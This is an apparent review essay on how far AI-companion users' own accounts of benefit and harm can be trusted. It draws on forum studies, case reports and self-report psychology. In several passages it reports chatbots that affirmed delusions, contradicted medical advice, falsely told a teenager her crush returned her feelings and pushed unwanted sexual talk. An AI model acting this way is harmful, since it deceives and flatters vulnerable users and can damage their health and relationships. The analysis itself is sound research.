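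*"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) analysed about 800 Reddit posts about losing an AI companion or seeing it change. Many users likewise wrote as if the companion were a separate being that the company had damaged or trapped, though a few regarded the companion and the software as the same thing. Posts about loss are likely to come from people with a grievance against a company, so other users may be less likely to write this way.

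Eom, Renner and Chinn (2026), in *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*, interviewed 20 long-term users recruited on Reddit. The users blamed companies for unwanted sexual messages, for safety filters that felt like punishment and for updates that changed a companion's character. They generally kept using AI companions anyway, but one user deleted a companion after two or three weeks because it kept turning conversations sexual. Eom and colleagues set out to criticise the companies and did not try to verify users' accounts, so their study is better evidence of whom users blame than of who was at fault.

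People make similar allowances for each other. According to the psychology paper *A Social Inference Model of Idealization and Devaluation*, people often attribute a liked person's good behaviour to character and bad behaviour to circumstances such as stress. Users with an AI partner can always attribute its bad behaviour to the company that runs it.

Users who blame the company are often partly right, since companies do change models and set filters. But in other cases the cause lies elsewhere. For example, another user had created the possessive Character.AI chatbot and based it on a character in a book that the woman who dated it did not know. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* says that AI companions "are designed to hold onto users tightly", but the interviews and chats show only what the chatbots wrote, not why they wrote it. A model could also have learned jealousy from romantic fiction without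 anyone at the company intending it.

People who blame the company may overstate the good their chatbot did, like the Replika user who excused hurtful messages as programming. Suppose a woman's AI partner comforts her on ten evenings, and then an update leaves her too upset to see her friends for a week. She may describe the ten evenings when asked what her partner has done for her, and mention the week only when asked about the company. Both answers are honest, but a fair estimate of the chatbot's relational effect has to include both the comfort and the harm from the update, whoever was responsible, because she would have experienced neither without the chatbot.

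Some of what users blame on companies may not be bad for them. The man in Brazil felt terrible whenever ChatGPT reminded him that it was an AI, and the DeepSeek user still remembers the refusals as painful. But being told to love someone in the real world might have helped her relationships with people more than a yes would have.

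## Forum posts and individual cases

Forum users write without a researcher's questions, unlike interviewees. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,506 posts from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, the forum that Lee and colleagues also studied. The posts run from December 2024, when the forum opened, to August 2025, when it had more than 27,000 members.

### What the members report

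Claude Sonnet 4, a language model, read each post and labelled it in 19 ways, including by the benefits and harms it mentioned.

| Reported in the post | Share of the 1,506 posts |
|---|---|
| Relationship began without being planned | 10.2% |
| Writer deliberately sought an AI companion | 6.5% |
| Less loneliness | 12.2% |
| Support available at any time | 11.9% |
| Better mental health | 6.2% |
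| Clear net benefit to the writer's life | 25.4% |
| Clear net harm | 3.0% |
| Emotional dependency | 9.5% |
| Confusion about what is real | 4.6% |
| Avoiding real relationships | 4.3% |
| Damage to relationships with family or friends | 2.1% |
| Suicidal thoughts | 1.7% |

Only about one post in six says how the relationship began. Of those, around 60% describe an unplanned start, usually because the writer had first used the chatbot for a practical task. The other 40% describe an intentional start, although Pataranutaporn and colleagues conclude that AI companionship "rarely begins intentionally". The forum's members also write mostly about ChatGPT, which people install for many reasons, whereas Replika users have chosen an app that sells companionship.

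Pride may also affect what people post. Newcomers tend to say in their introductions that they weren't looking for love, and some add that they aren't lonely. Someone who did go looking because they were lonely might leave that out.

Posts reporting a clear benefit outnumber those reporting clear harm by more than eight to one, and some credit the chatbot with specific changes. One member had steadily cut down on alcohol for a week with "huge help" from an AI partner called Vale. Another, who has borderline personality disorder, finds talking to people exhausting because any glance can feel like a judgement. Talking to the chatbot leaves this person with more energy for human friends.

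The balance is much closer for relationships with other people. Only 137 posts address the effect on these relationships. About 47 describe an improvement, 30 damage and 60 a neutral or mixed effect. In the Pew and Verasight polls, users were also more positive about their feelings than about their dealings with others.

Some of the damage came from other people's reactions. One member told the people closest to them about the AI partner, and felt rejected when those people were distraught. This rift counts as an effect of the chatbot on the member's relationships, even if the chatbot never criticized the people involved.

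### Popular posts on a friendly forum

Reddit gave Pataranutaporn and colleagues only the forum's top-ranked posts, and members' votes help decide the ranking. A wedding photo probably gets more votes than a post about leaving an AI partner for a person. The forum also restricts who can take part and exists to support people in these relationships, so members who come to regret theirs have good reason to leave quietly. The researchers acknowledge that all this favours positive accounts. Only 1.9% of the posts contain warnings to others about risks.

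Other collections of Reddit posts can contain mostly happy users or mostly unhappy ones, depending on which posts the researchers chose. *Technically Love* (2026), which covers a wider range of forums, puts 200 posts under positive intimate relationships and 85 under addiction, overreliance and harm to mental health. UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) describes a study of 334 posts, all by people who called themselves addicted or worried that they might be.

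The percentages also describe posts rather than people, and one member can write ten posts about the same improvement. In 71% of posts the writer mentions no harm, but many of these posts are about something else, such as pictures of the couple. *Me and My Bot* (Fabes, 2026) found that only 45% of 5,504 posts from eight companion forums concerned the writer's own relationship with a chatbot, even though the search favoured posts about relationships. The statement in *My Boyfriend is AI* that 72.1% of users are single is unreliable for the same reason, because that figure includes every post whose writer didn't mention a partner.

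The team had a second language model, GPT-5-nano, label the same posts, and the two models agreed only moderately. Where a post could have several labels, the overlap averaged 0.506, on a scale where 1 means identical choices. For example, if one model labels a post "less loneliness" and "always available" and the other labels it "always available" and "safe space", they share one label out of three and score 0.33. For questions with a single answer, the average rank correlation was 0.516, which is hard to interpret because answers such as a post's emotional tone have no natural order. GPT-5-nano, the smaller model, may have made most of the mistakes, but the check did not include human readers, so both models could also have agreed on wrong labels.

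Labelling errors matter most where the counts are small. If nine of the posts labelled as showing improved relationships actually described damaged ones, posts about damage would outnumber posts about improvement by 39 to 38. Errors are much less likely to reverse the finding that more posts describe benefit than harm to people's lives as a whole. The selection of posts is a bigger worry for that finding.

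"Emotional dependency" isn't a diagnosis either. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports that a review of 12 studies found people can form meaningful bonds with chatbots, but that the studies did not show a distinct behavioural addiction. The forum study also has no comparison group, unlike *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025), which compares Replika users on Reddit with matched users.

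### Three years of r/ChatGPT

People also write about attachment to chatbots on forums that aren't about companionship. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) covers 137,154 posts written on a general ChatGPT forum between December 2022 and November 2025. The posts came from 89,346 people, most of whom posted only once, so no small group of enthusiasts dominates. The researchers used software to identify recurring topics, then used a language model to label the posts.

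About 2.1% of the posts concerned attachment or companionship and 1.6% concerned emotional support or therapy. Only 364 posts were about both. Among posts about therapy alone, 20% also told a personal story of ChatGPT's positive impact, compared with 4.9% of those about companionship alone. People who credit ChatGPT with improving their lives often don't describe it as company, so a survey that asked only about friendship with AI would miss many of them.

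Posts on both topics became more common after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a new model for ChatGPT, in May 2024. Dai and colleagues show that regular monitoring of the forum could have detected the growth in therapy posts by that October, months before OpenAI publicly acknowledged the problem. They are careful not to claim that GPT-4o caused the rise, and there are good reasons for caution:

- Their method allowed a trend to change direction only on the dates of twelve major releases. It can show that May 2024 fits better than the other eleven, but not that the change began that day.
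- ChatGPT had gained a memory for earlier conversations only a month before, which may have made it better company.
- People post what seems worth posting. As questions about logging in and other basics became rarer, posts about feelings would have made up a larger share even if their number had stayed the same.

The forum was especially busy in the week after OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025. Of 1,332 posts complaining about the change, at least 406 (30.5%) involved emotional engagement. An industry report that Dai and colleagues cite classed only about 2% of ChatGPT messages as social or emotional. They take the difference as some evidence of how much these conversations matter to people. This seems right, though the first figure is a share of complaints and the second a share of messages. Someone who used GPT-4o for spreadsheets lost little and had no reason to post, so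 the 30.5% doesn't measure how many users were attached.

### When the company takes the model away

About one in six of the posts from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI concerned model updates and loss. One member said the AI partner's disappearance felt like the death of a good friend, with no chance to say goodbye. Another, whose partner ran on GPT-4o, applied for 13-hour shifts to earn the money to "get my baby back", a change in working life that pay records could confirm.

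OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days of the August protests. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 #keep4o posts on X from 6 to 14 August. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks; 6% did both. One user, who had named a companion Rui, wrote that "without the 4o, he's not Rui". Another, who ran a creative business with the model as a "partner", called its loss "a huge blow to business". Two people labelled every post and agreed closely, which makes these labels more trustworthy than those in the r/MyBoyfriendIsAI study.

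OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good in February 2026, with about two weeks' notice. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, followed the same hashtag from August 2025 to the end of March 2026 and collected 61,846 posts. A language model found an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o in 22,879 of them, and 36.7% of these cited trust or the relationship. Other common reasons were users' rights and the lack of an equal replacement. Posts citing trust or the relationship made up about 15% of all posts clear enough to classify.

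Few people wrote these posts. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270, an average of almost ten each. The posts were also part of a campaign, and Lai notes that people may exaggerate grief when they write for an audience.

How users describe their attachment to a chatbot can depend on their audience, as a later loss in China shows. On 15 July 2026, new rules took effect that forbid chatbots from encouraging emotional dependence that harms users' real relationships, and at least two large platforms shut down the humanlike characters that users had created. The 凤凰网 feature *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* ("My AI lover disappeared this summer", 2026) reports that users protesting in public seemed to avoid the word "love". They said they were defending their digital intellectual property and had no emotional dependence on the characters. Admitting to such dependence would have supported the case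 for the rules, whereas #keep4o campaigners could hope that grief would change OpenAI's mind.

The reporters spoke to more than ten people, including Cheng Yu, a woman in her twenties who runs a hotpot restaurant in Shandong and often works until nearly one in the morning. Her rough, cracked hands made her wonder how she could ever hold someone's hand, and her AI partner, Ai Rui, used to comfort her about them. A month after the shutdown, she was so distracted that she cut herself while chopping vegetables and did not notice. She had never told anyone about the relationship, so no friend could confirm how she was before or after. The loss is easier to verify, because when she tried to send a last message, the app showed that the character had been deleted.

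Users' grief after a company withdraws a chatbot model or feature is stronger evidence of cause and effect than most of the changes users attribute to chatbots, because the company chooses the date. A breakup may lead one person to start talking to a chatbot, but personal troubles are not what upsets thousands of users at once on the day a model disappears. When Luka removed erotic role-play from Replika in 2023, the share of negative posts on Reddit rose and stayed higher for close to a month, according to research that Smith and colleagues describe. This shows that the change upset people who post, but not how many other users were not bothered by it.

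Withdrawals could also help to test social displacement. If a chatbot had been replacing time with friends, at least some users should see their friends more once it is gone. *After the lights go out*, a study of a shutdown in China, notes that users of an earlier companion app described changes in their social behaviour after it closed, but some also moved their companion to another service. Researchers would need to know whom users saw before and after the shutdown, information that hashtagged posts rarely include.

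### Four cases with a second witness

Case reports are best when someone other than the user has seen the evidence. Three of the reports below come from doctors and one from a journalist.

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who came to an emergency department after a week of increasingly disturbed behaviour. In excerpts from his conversations, the chatbot appeared to support his delusions and contradict medical advice. The excerpts are good evidence of what the chatbot wrote, but much weaker evidence that it caused the episode, because the doctors attributed the episode to a substance. The chatbot could still have made the delusions more persistent or the man less willing to accept treatment.

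A 13-year-old girl arrived at a London hospital with delusions of grandeur, hearing the voices of ancestors and politicians. Her parents had confiscated her phone and found thousands of messages to a chatbot, going back three months. Aquilina (2026) reports in *Digital Echo Chambers* that the chatbot had falsely told her that someone she liked returned her feelings. When she asked about past lives and ancestral practices, its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers.

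The timing fits, and so does the content, since she later heard the voices of ancestors. But she brought up past lives herself, and she may already have been developing unusual beliefs when she asked. She also had a cold, a slight fever and fluctuating confusion, and had not slept at all for a week. Her doctors tested extensively for a physical illness. The false news about the person she liked is a separate harm that bears directly on her relationships. A girl who believes such news may embarrass herself or lose a friend, whether or not she becomes psychotic.

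In a third case, the patient's withdrawal came before his heavy chatbot use, so the chatbot was probably not the original cause. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who had withdrawn socially and believed that online media contained coded messages for him. Doctors diagnosed psychosis and prescribed medication. Six weeks later he had improved little, and his parents reported that he was increasingly secretive. He had gone from a few hours of games and social media to spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. The chatbot may have hindered his recovery. But a relative who knew only about those evenings could easily have concluded that it had caused his withdrawal, which had begun earlier.

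*Tell Everyone* (Cole, 2026) describes the fourth case, Austin, who died by suicide at 40 after talking to ChatGPT. He had allegedly become emotionally reliant on the chatbot. Cole tells his story through his former partner, Megan, who wants to warn others. She knew him well, but a former partner sees only part of someone's life, and people who lose someone to suicide often search for a reason. Unlike the 30 students who credited Replika with stopping a suicide attempt, Austin can't describe his own thoughts, although his messages may show some of what passed between him and ChatGPT.

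Breakups, divorces and lost jobs are harder to judge, because usually no doctor examines anyone and each side may explain the events differently. One member of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI was torn between a boyfriend and an AI partner called Cipher. The member wrote that the couple rarely had problems, but that the boyfriend had become uncomfortable with Cipher. If they separated, he might say that a chatbot had ended the relationship. The member might say that his jealousy had ended it, or that Cipher had shown what a caring partner could be like. All three explanations could be sincere, and the records of the breakup would be the same for each. The chats would be more useful, because they could show whether Cipher encouraged the member to leave and whether the couple's arguments had begun before the member started talking to it.

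### What cases can establish

The excerpts from the man in his thirties come from a single case, but it is well documented and shows that a chatbot can support a patient's delusion in conversation. This is reason enough for companies to test for this behavior and for doctors to ask about it.

Cases can also suggest how harm develops. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* describes a path in which a person starts with practical tasks and moves on to personal questions. The chatbot agrees too readily, and the person's beliefs grow stronger and stranger with each exchange. This is plausible, but many contented members of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI say they met their partners through the same first two steps, so those steps alone do not show that someone is in danger. A warning sign, if there is one, is more likely to come later, when the chatbot begins to confirm beliefs that nobody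 else shares.

*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) covered 119 articles, of which only seven focused on psychosis. It describes individual reports and untested allegations in lawsuits as "neither population-representative nor causal". To illustrate the problem with invented but realistic numbers, suppose that 100 million people use chatbots and that one person in 5,000 has a first psychotic episode each year. Then 20,000 users would have one every year even if chatbots had no effect, and many would have been talking to a chatbot in the weeks before. Journalists and doctors could collect many such cases, and the collection would look much the same if chatbots had caused a tenth of the episodes.

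Published cases could also make the problem look smaller than it is. *The Parallel Consultation* reports that some patients tell their doctors that they use a chatbot but not what they have told it. Doctors may therefore miss cases in which the chatbot played a part. OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users, or more than a million people, show signs of severe distress such as suicidal thoughts or delusions, according to Diel and colleagues. This estimate doesn't show how many of them ChatGPT made worse, and some may have felt better after the conversation.

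To better estimate the effect of chatbots on psychosis, clinics could ask every new patient with psychosis how much they had used chatbots in the previous year, and ask similar people without psychosis the same question. Heavier use among the patients would be a reason for concern. Researchers would still have to find out when each patient first became ill, because someone who is already withdrawing from other people, like the 19-year-old, may turn to a chatbot as a result.

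## Why a sincere account can be wrong about the cause

A user who says a chatbot made them more confident may be no more confident than before, or may be more confident for some other reason. Psychologists were studying both mistakes decades before people credited chatbots with changing their lives.

### Guessing at one's own reasons

In a 1970s experiment described in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but nobody gave its position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that position could have mattered. In one of several similar experiments in the paper, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. The word pairs raised the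 share of answers they hinted at, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. Asked why they had thought of Tide, students said things like "My mother uses Tide". That may well have been true, but it was just as true of students who hadn't seen the word pairs, so it doesn't explain the increase.

People also credit causes that had no effect. Some students watched a documentary while a power saw ran in the hall outside. The noise made no detectable difference to their ratings of the film, yet 55% of those who heard it said it had lowered at least one of their ratings.

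Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked for a cause judge which causes seem plausible, much as an outsider would, rather than recalling the cause from memory. In a test of this idea, women read a job applicant's file in which five details varied, such as whether she had spilled coffee during the interview. They then rated her and said how each detail had influenced them. Other people, who had not seen the file, guessed how such details would influence them. The readers' explanations closely matched these guesses, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.99. Both groups were right about what influenced ratings of intelligence, where it is common knowledge that good grades count. But the readers' explanations of how much they liked the applicant had a correlation of −0.31 with the real influences.

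That last figure is less reliable than it looks, because it compares averages for just five details. The averages also can't show whether some individual readers understood their own reactions. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed earlier research selectively and that their participants may have responded to cues about what the experimenters expected. In the film experiment, for instance, the experimenter apologised for the noise before asking whether it had mattered, which could have led participants to say yes. Nisbett and Wilson also acknowledge that they chose situations where they expected people to be wrong.

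Nisbett and Wilson expect people to be right about a cause when it is noticeable and plausible and there are few other plausible causes. A chatbot that someone talks to every night is certainly much more noticeable than the position of some stockings, and most people would find it a plausible source of comfort. But over several months there are many other plausible causes, and people also name noticeable, plausible things as causes when those had no effect, as they did with the power saw. The delay matters too, because Nisbett and Wilson's participants answered within minutes, while chatbot users often look back over a year or more.

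Researchers could adapt the comparison with outsiders by asking people who have never used a companion app what they think it would do for them. If these outsiders predict the same gains in confidence that users report, the users may partly be repeating a common belief. Details that outsiders would not guess, such as the plan that let a disabled user text Replika when she went out, are more likely to come from experience.

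### Remembering a worse past

Conway and Ross (1984) had students rate their own study skills, then randomly assigned them to a study-skills course or a waiting list. The course did not improve their grades. Afterwards, the students who took it remembered their earlier skills as worse than they had rated them at the time, so they believed they had improved. The students on the waiting list showed no such bias. For example, a student who rated herself six out of ten both before and after the course, but remembers having been a four, will believe she improved by two points.

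The students had put time into a course that was supposed to help, and they expected it to have worked. Someone who has spent a year confiding in an app marketed as a caring friend may also expect it to have helped.

Anne Wilson and Michael Ross found that people who haven't taken a course also judge their distant past selves more harshly than their present selves, even when ratings made at the time show no improvement (*From chump to champ*, 2001). They think people do this to feel good about who they are now. *A Cognitive–Ecological Approach to Temporal Self-Appraisals* (2024) reports six experiments with 1,796 people that found no evidence of such a motive. Its explanation is that people tend to keep their good qualities, so the qualities that distinguish their past selves are mostly bad. Under either explanation, a long-term chatbot user could remember being worse off at the start than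 they were.

People can report an expected benefit even when they are in a comparison group. *Cognitive training with casual video games* describes a brain-training trial in which 33% and 44% of people in two groups that played reasoning and memory games said the study had changed their daily activities for the better. So did 37% of a group that played other games for comparison. Perhaps all the games helped equally. But 12.5% of people who played no games for the study said the same, which suggests how often people will say yes to such a question even without training.

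People who overstate a benefit may still have benefited. *A comparison of conventional and retrospective measures of change in symptoms* found that patients' scores were better after hernia or gallbladder surgery than before it, but the improvement was smaller than the one patients reported when looking back.

### Growth after a trauma or a breakup

Many people say that a trauma made them stronger or brought them closer to others. In *Does self-reported posttraumatic growth reflect genuine positive change?* (2009), Frazier, Tennen and colleagues gave students questionnaires twice, two months apart. The 122 students who went through a traumatic event in between also reported how much they had grown because of it, and the researchers compared these reports with the changes in their scores. On the broadest measure, the correlation was 0.22, so perceived growth accounted for only about 5% of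 the variation in measured growth. Students who reported more growth tended to have become more distressed, whereas measured growth was associated with a decrease in distress.

Boals, Bedford and Callahan (2019), in *Perceptions of Change after a Trauma and Perceived Posttraumatic Growth*, repeated the study with 64 students who went through a traumatic event during a semester. Again, the growth students credited to the event did not match the measured change, with a correlation of −0.22, not significantly different from zero.

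But the same students' answers matched measured change much more closely when Boals and colleagues asked how they were doing now and how they had been doing at the start of the semester, without mentioning the trauma. The difference between these two answers had a correlation of 0.67 with measured change, partly because both calculations use the same rating of how the student is doing now. Students' memories of their starting point were only moderately accurate, with a correlation of 0.59 across everyone who finished the study. Even so, the comparison suggests that a survey of chatbot users should ask how many friends they see now and how many they saw last spring, without mentioning the chatbot.

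On average, the 64 students rated themselves slightly lower than they remembered being at the start of the semester, but in the same sitting they credited the trauma with some growth. These answers conflict less than they seem to, because the growth questionnaire gives no way to report getting worse. A survey that asks only how a chatbot has helped has the same flaw.

Owenz and Fowers (2019), in *Perceived post-traumatic growth may not reflect actual positive change*, studied breakups, which are closer to the experiences of many chatbot users. They questioned 599 students who were in a relationship at the start of a semester, 100 of whom had broken up by the end. According to Jarrett (2022), in *New findings suggest post-traumatic growth may often be illusory*, those 100 improved no more than the students who stayed together, but felt that the breakup had changed them for the better. The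 feeling was stronger in optimists and in those who found the breakup most distressing. Someone who talks to a chatbot after a breakup may have the same sense of growth and may credit the chatbot for it.

Mangelsdorf, Eid and Luhmann (2018) combined 122 studies that followed people over time, with over 98,000 participants, and found that self-esteem and relationships improved after both good and bad events. So a user who says their relationships improved after a hard year may well be right about the change. But if relationships tend to improve after such different events, the event itself may not be the main reason.

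All of these studies compare people's beliefs with measured change, which isn't the same as an effect. Suppose a man's score on a loneliness scale rises from 60 to 62 over a difficult winter, but would have risen to 66 without his chatbot. If he says the chatbot made him less lonely, he seems to be wrong because his score rose, but he is less lonely than he would have been without it.

### Starting at a bad moment

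A user can remember everything correctly and still credit a chatbot with an improvement that would have come anyway. The clearest example is regression to the mean. Suppose that a loneliness scale has a mean of 50, and that people's scores on two occasions some months apart have a correlation of 0.7. People who start using a chatbot when they score 65 are 15 points above the mean. If the chatbot has no effect at all, their expected later score is:

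50 + 0.7 × (65 − 50) = 60.5

The 4.5-point fall happens because a score depends partly on how lonely someone usually is and partly on how their week is going. Among people who score 65, more are having an unusually bad time than an unusually good one. By the second measurement, many of those bad times have passed.

Some people will improve far more than the average. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 at both measurements, about 74% of the group will be less lonely at the second, and about 22% will have scores at least ten points lower. People in that 22% would have a striking change to describe, and an interviewer looking for people whose lives had changed since they began using a chatbot could recruit every participant from among them.

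The size of the expected fall depends on the assumptions. With a correlation of 0.5, which is more likely when the two measurements are further apart, the expected later score would be 57.5. If chatbot users come from a lonelier group with a mean of 60, a score of 65 is only slightly worse than usual for them, and a correlation of 0.7 would give an expected later score of 63.5. Regression can also make a harmless chatbot look harmful. Someone who tries one out of curiosity during a good period might score 40 at the time. Under the original assumptions, their expected later score would be 43, and they may conclude that the chatbot made them lonelier.

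To separate regression from a real effect, researchers need to compare chatbot users with similar people who don't use one. Suppose the non-users' average score falls from 65 to 60.5, while the users' average falls from 65 to 58.5. The chatbot then accounts for 2 points of its users' 6.5-point improvement. A typical user who credited it with the whole improvement would be right that it helped, but would overestimate the help about threefold.

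### Who starts, and who admits to it

Self-selection can make chatbots look more helpful than they are. Suppose that 40% of lonely people who have resolved to meet others make a new friend within three months, compared with 10% of those who have not, whether or not they use a chatbot. If 80% of lonely chatbot users have made that resolution but only 30% of lonely non-users have, then 34% of the users will make a friend, compared with 19% of the non-users. Chatbots will seem to help, both to researchers who compare the groups and to users who compare themselves with a lonely friend who doesn't use one.

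A user could correct for this by remembering that they made the resolution before they installed the app. But resolutions seldom have a clear date, and a person could easily misremember theirs as beginning with the first conversation. Self-selection can also make chatbots look harmful, if the people who start using one are already withdrawing from their friends. And surveys of current users miss those who quit.

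Stigma can lead people to hide their chatbot use from friends and researchers. Friends who don't know about the chatbot can't correct the user's story, for instance by pointing out that the user had cheered up before starting to use it. Some people counted as non-users in a comparison group may also be hiding their use, which would make any real difference between the groups look smaller.

Users who are open about a relationship with a chatbot may end up defending it. Someone whose friends call the relationship crazy has a reason to recall how the chatbot helped them and to play down any harm. Users can also blame a chatbot too much. A man whose girlfriend left him because he neglected her may find it easier to tell people that he got hooked on a chatbot, because many of them already believe that chatbots are addictive.

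Researchers can get around some of the secrecy with a list experiment. They ask half of the participants how many of four ordinary things they have done, and ask the other half about the same four plus confiding in a chatbot about a partner. If the averages are 2.0 and 2.2, about 20% have confided in a chatbot about a partner, and nobody has had to admit to it. The method needs a large sample and can't show what came of confiding in the chatbot.

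### A story the chatbot helps to write

A chatbot can also suggest an explanation to its user. It might write, "You're so much more confident than when we first talked", and a month later the user may remember this as something they noticed themselves.

Nisbett and Wilson describe a 1973 experiment in which Goethals and Reckman used group discussions to change high school students' opinions on busing, the policy of transporting children to other schools to integrate them racially. Each group had three students who agreed with one another and a fourth who was secretly working with the researchers and argued the other side. Most of the students who had supported busing came to oppose it. When asked to recall their original opinion, they remembered, on average, having opposed busing all along, even though the researchers had told them that they would check their answers. No student reported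 that the discussion had changed their mind. Students who had not been in a discussion remembered their opinions accurately.

A chatbot may be more persuasive than the fourth student in some respects, since it can repeat the same point every evening for months. It also usually gets only one side of a quarrel. If a woman tells it that her boyfriend never listens and it agrees, she may come to remember their whole relationship that way, including the years when he did listen. But she has far more experience of her boyfriend than the students had of busing, so her opinion of him may be harder to change. How often chatbots change people's memories this way is an open question, though saved conversations could show whether the user or the chatbot first suggested an explanation.

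The students in the experiment gave the discussion too little credit, which suggests that people can also underestimate a chatbot's influence. A man who decides to leave his wife after months of talking to a chatbot might sincerely say that it only listened. Most chatbot users in the Pew poll said that chatbots had no effect on their relationships, and some of them may be wrong for the same reason.

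### One partner's account

When a couple breaks up, the person who used a chatbot knows only part of what happened. Suppose a woman talks to ChatGPT every night and says her husband's silence at dinner drove her to it. She knows how lonely she felt and what she typed. He may know that he went quiet because he was about to lose his job and hadn't told her. Neither knows both facts, and the explanation for the breakup may depend on both.

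She could also have the order of events backwards. In another of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, students watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent and acted either warmly or coldly. Students who saw the cold version found his accent and mannerisms irritating, and said that these made them like him less. His accent was essentially the same in both versions, so their dislike made the accent irritating. In the same way, a woman who has grown fond of a chatbot and cooler towards her husband might start to mind a silence that had never bothered her. She might then sincerely name it as the reason she turned to the chatbot.

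Interviewing the husband too would help, especially with dates. If both say that he went quiet in March and she installed the app in May, the silence probably came first. They could still agree on a wrong explanation, because they have heard the same popular ideas about why marriages fail. They may also disagree about whether the effect was good, since her life may have improved after she left him while his got worse.

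### What users know best

Users can still be reliable about other parts of their experience. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that people know more than any observer about their own history, emotions and plans, and about what they were paying attention to. If a user says that talking to Replika felt comforting, a researcher has no better source on how it felt.

People's knowledge of their own intentions also helps researchers explain how a chatbot could have an effect. The woman who made friends at college after Replika's pep talks knows whether she was thinking of its advice when she approached someone, and researchers who hear her account know what to look for in other students. A loneliness scale given in June and October would have shown only that she felt better.

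Interviews and case reports are also better than trials at finding rare harms. If a chatbot seriously harms one user in 1,000, a trial that gives it to 200 people has about an 82% chance of including nobody who is seriously harmed. Even if the trial includes one such person, the researchers may not ask the right question. A questionnaire about loneliness and friendship would not pick up the nightmares that one Replika user had after a disturbing role play, or the diet plans that a chatbot gave someone with an eating disorder.

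Researchers' measures also rest on assumptions. Many loneliness scales ask whether there is anyone you can turn to. A user who counts their chatbot will score as less lonely than before, even if they see the same people. Another user in the same position might answer only about humans, and their score won't change. Researchers would have to ask both users what they meant to discover why only one score improved.

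Comparing scores from before and after also works only if people use the scale the same way both times. *Communication skills training and the conceptual structure of empathy among medical students* explains why they may not. Students who know little about empathy can't judge their own very well, and training may make them more aware of how much they lack. They may then rate themselves lower even though they are no less empathetic. After the training, the researchers therefore had 295 Japanese medical students rate how empathetic they had been before it, but conceded that students tend to assume they must have learned something.

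The same thing could happen to the young woman who said that Character.AI taught her to recognise her emotions. If asked before using it, she might have rated her self-control highly because she didn't yet notice how often she lashed out. Her later view of her earlier self-control could then be more accurate than the original rating. Some of the students in Conway and Ross's course may also have been right to lower their opinion of their earlier skills. But that would not mean they had improved, and their grades suggest that they had not.

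### What each side can conclude

Users' sincere accounts show that many of them feel helped or harmed, and are usually reliable about what they did and roughly when. A few detailed accounts are enough to show that a particular kind of effect is plausible and worth testing. But even a thousand would not show how large the effect is, or whether it is good on average. Most of the errors described here bias many accounts in the same direction, so collecting more accounts does not cancel them out.

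Sincerity and vivid detail don't establish that a chatbot caused a change, but the chatbot may still have had an effect. The calculation for people who start at 65 assumes that the chatbot has no effect, so it can't show that this is true. The studies of stockings and traumas don't show how often chatbot users are wrong. Showing that a particular user is mistaken requires evidence about that user, such as an old message showing that they made the new friends before they installed the app.

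Accounts of quick, repeated effects, like the autistic man's 20 minutes with Kindroid, deserve more trust than accounts of slow ones. A man who says that two years with a chatbot made him a better husband may be just as honest, but he has probably changed for many other reasons in that time, and his wife may not agree that he is better.

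## Users' accounts compared with their chats and posts

Chats and forum posts don't depend on a user's memory, because people wrote them at the time. Researchers have compared them with what users of Character.AI, Replika and ChatGPT say in surveys and interviews. These records also have errors. A chat shows what someone typed but not whether they meant it, and people write forum posts for strangers to read.

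### Main uses and other uses

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI through Prolific and paid some of them to donate their chats. Their paper, *The Rise of AI Companions: How Human-Chatbot Relationships Influence Well-Being*, first appeared as a preprint in 2025. (It shares only its main title with the report on the Elon poll.)

In the survey, only 11.8% of users chose companionship as their main use of the chatbots. But 51% used words such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner" when asked to describe their relationship with the chatbots in a few keywords. Among those who had chosen a different main use, 47% used such words.

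Users' answers about their main use of Character.AI and about seeing a character as a friend don't conflict. Someone who uses it mostly for fun can also think of a favourite character as a friend, and the question about main use let them pick only one option. Stanford HAI's news release, *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), calls the difference a disparity.

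The wording probably widened the gap too. The survey's option for companionship was labelled "Social/Relational", which it defined as seeing chatbots as a "human-like means of interaction with social value", or using them to strengthen interactions with other people. A man with an AI girlfriend might not recognise himself in that definition. The keyword question, however, gave "friend", "system", "partner" and "tool" as example answers, and two of the four suggest companionship. The Elon poll had the same problem, since more people accept the word "friend" when a pollster offers it.

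The survey was also open only to people who had talked to at least three different chatbots. This excluded anyone who had talked only to a single AI partner, so 11.8% may be too low for Character.AI users in general.

### What the donated chats add

Participants who donated chats earned another $20. They used a browser extension that let them remove anything sensitive before donating. The preprint reports 244 donors and 4,363 chat sessions, while the final version reports 237 donors and 4,664 sessions. Donors chose which conversations to share, although Stanford HAI describes the transcripts as complete. Participants were more likely to donate if they were more willing to tell chatbots personal things or had lower well-being.

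One language model summarised each session, and another sorted the summaries by type of use. Human checkers agreed with the sorting 93% of the time. Among donors who had chosen something other than companionship as their main use, 47.8% had at least one session that the software classed as companionship, a use their answer did not show.

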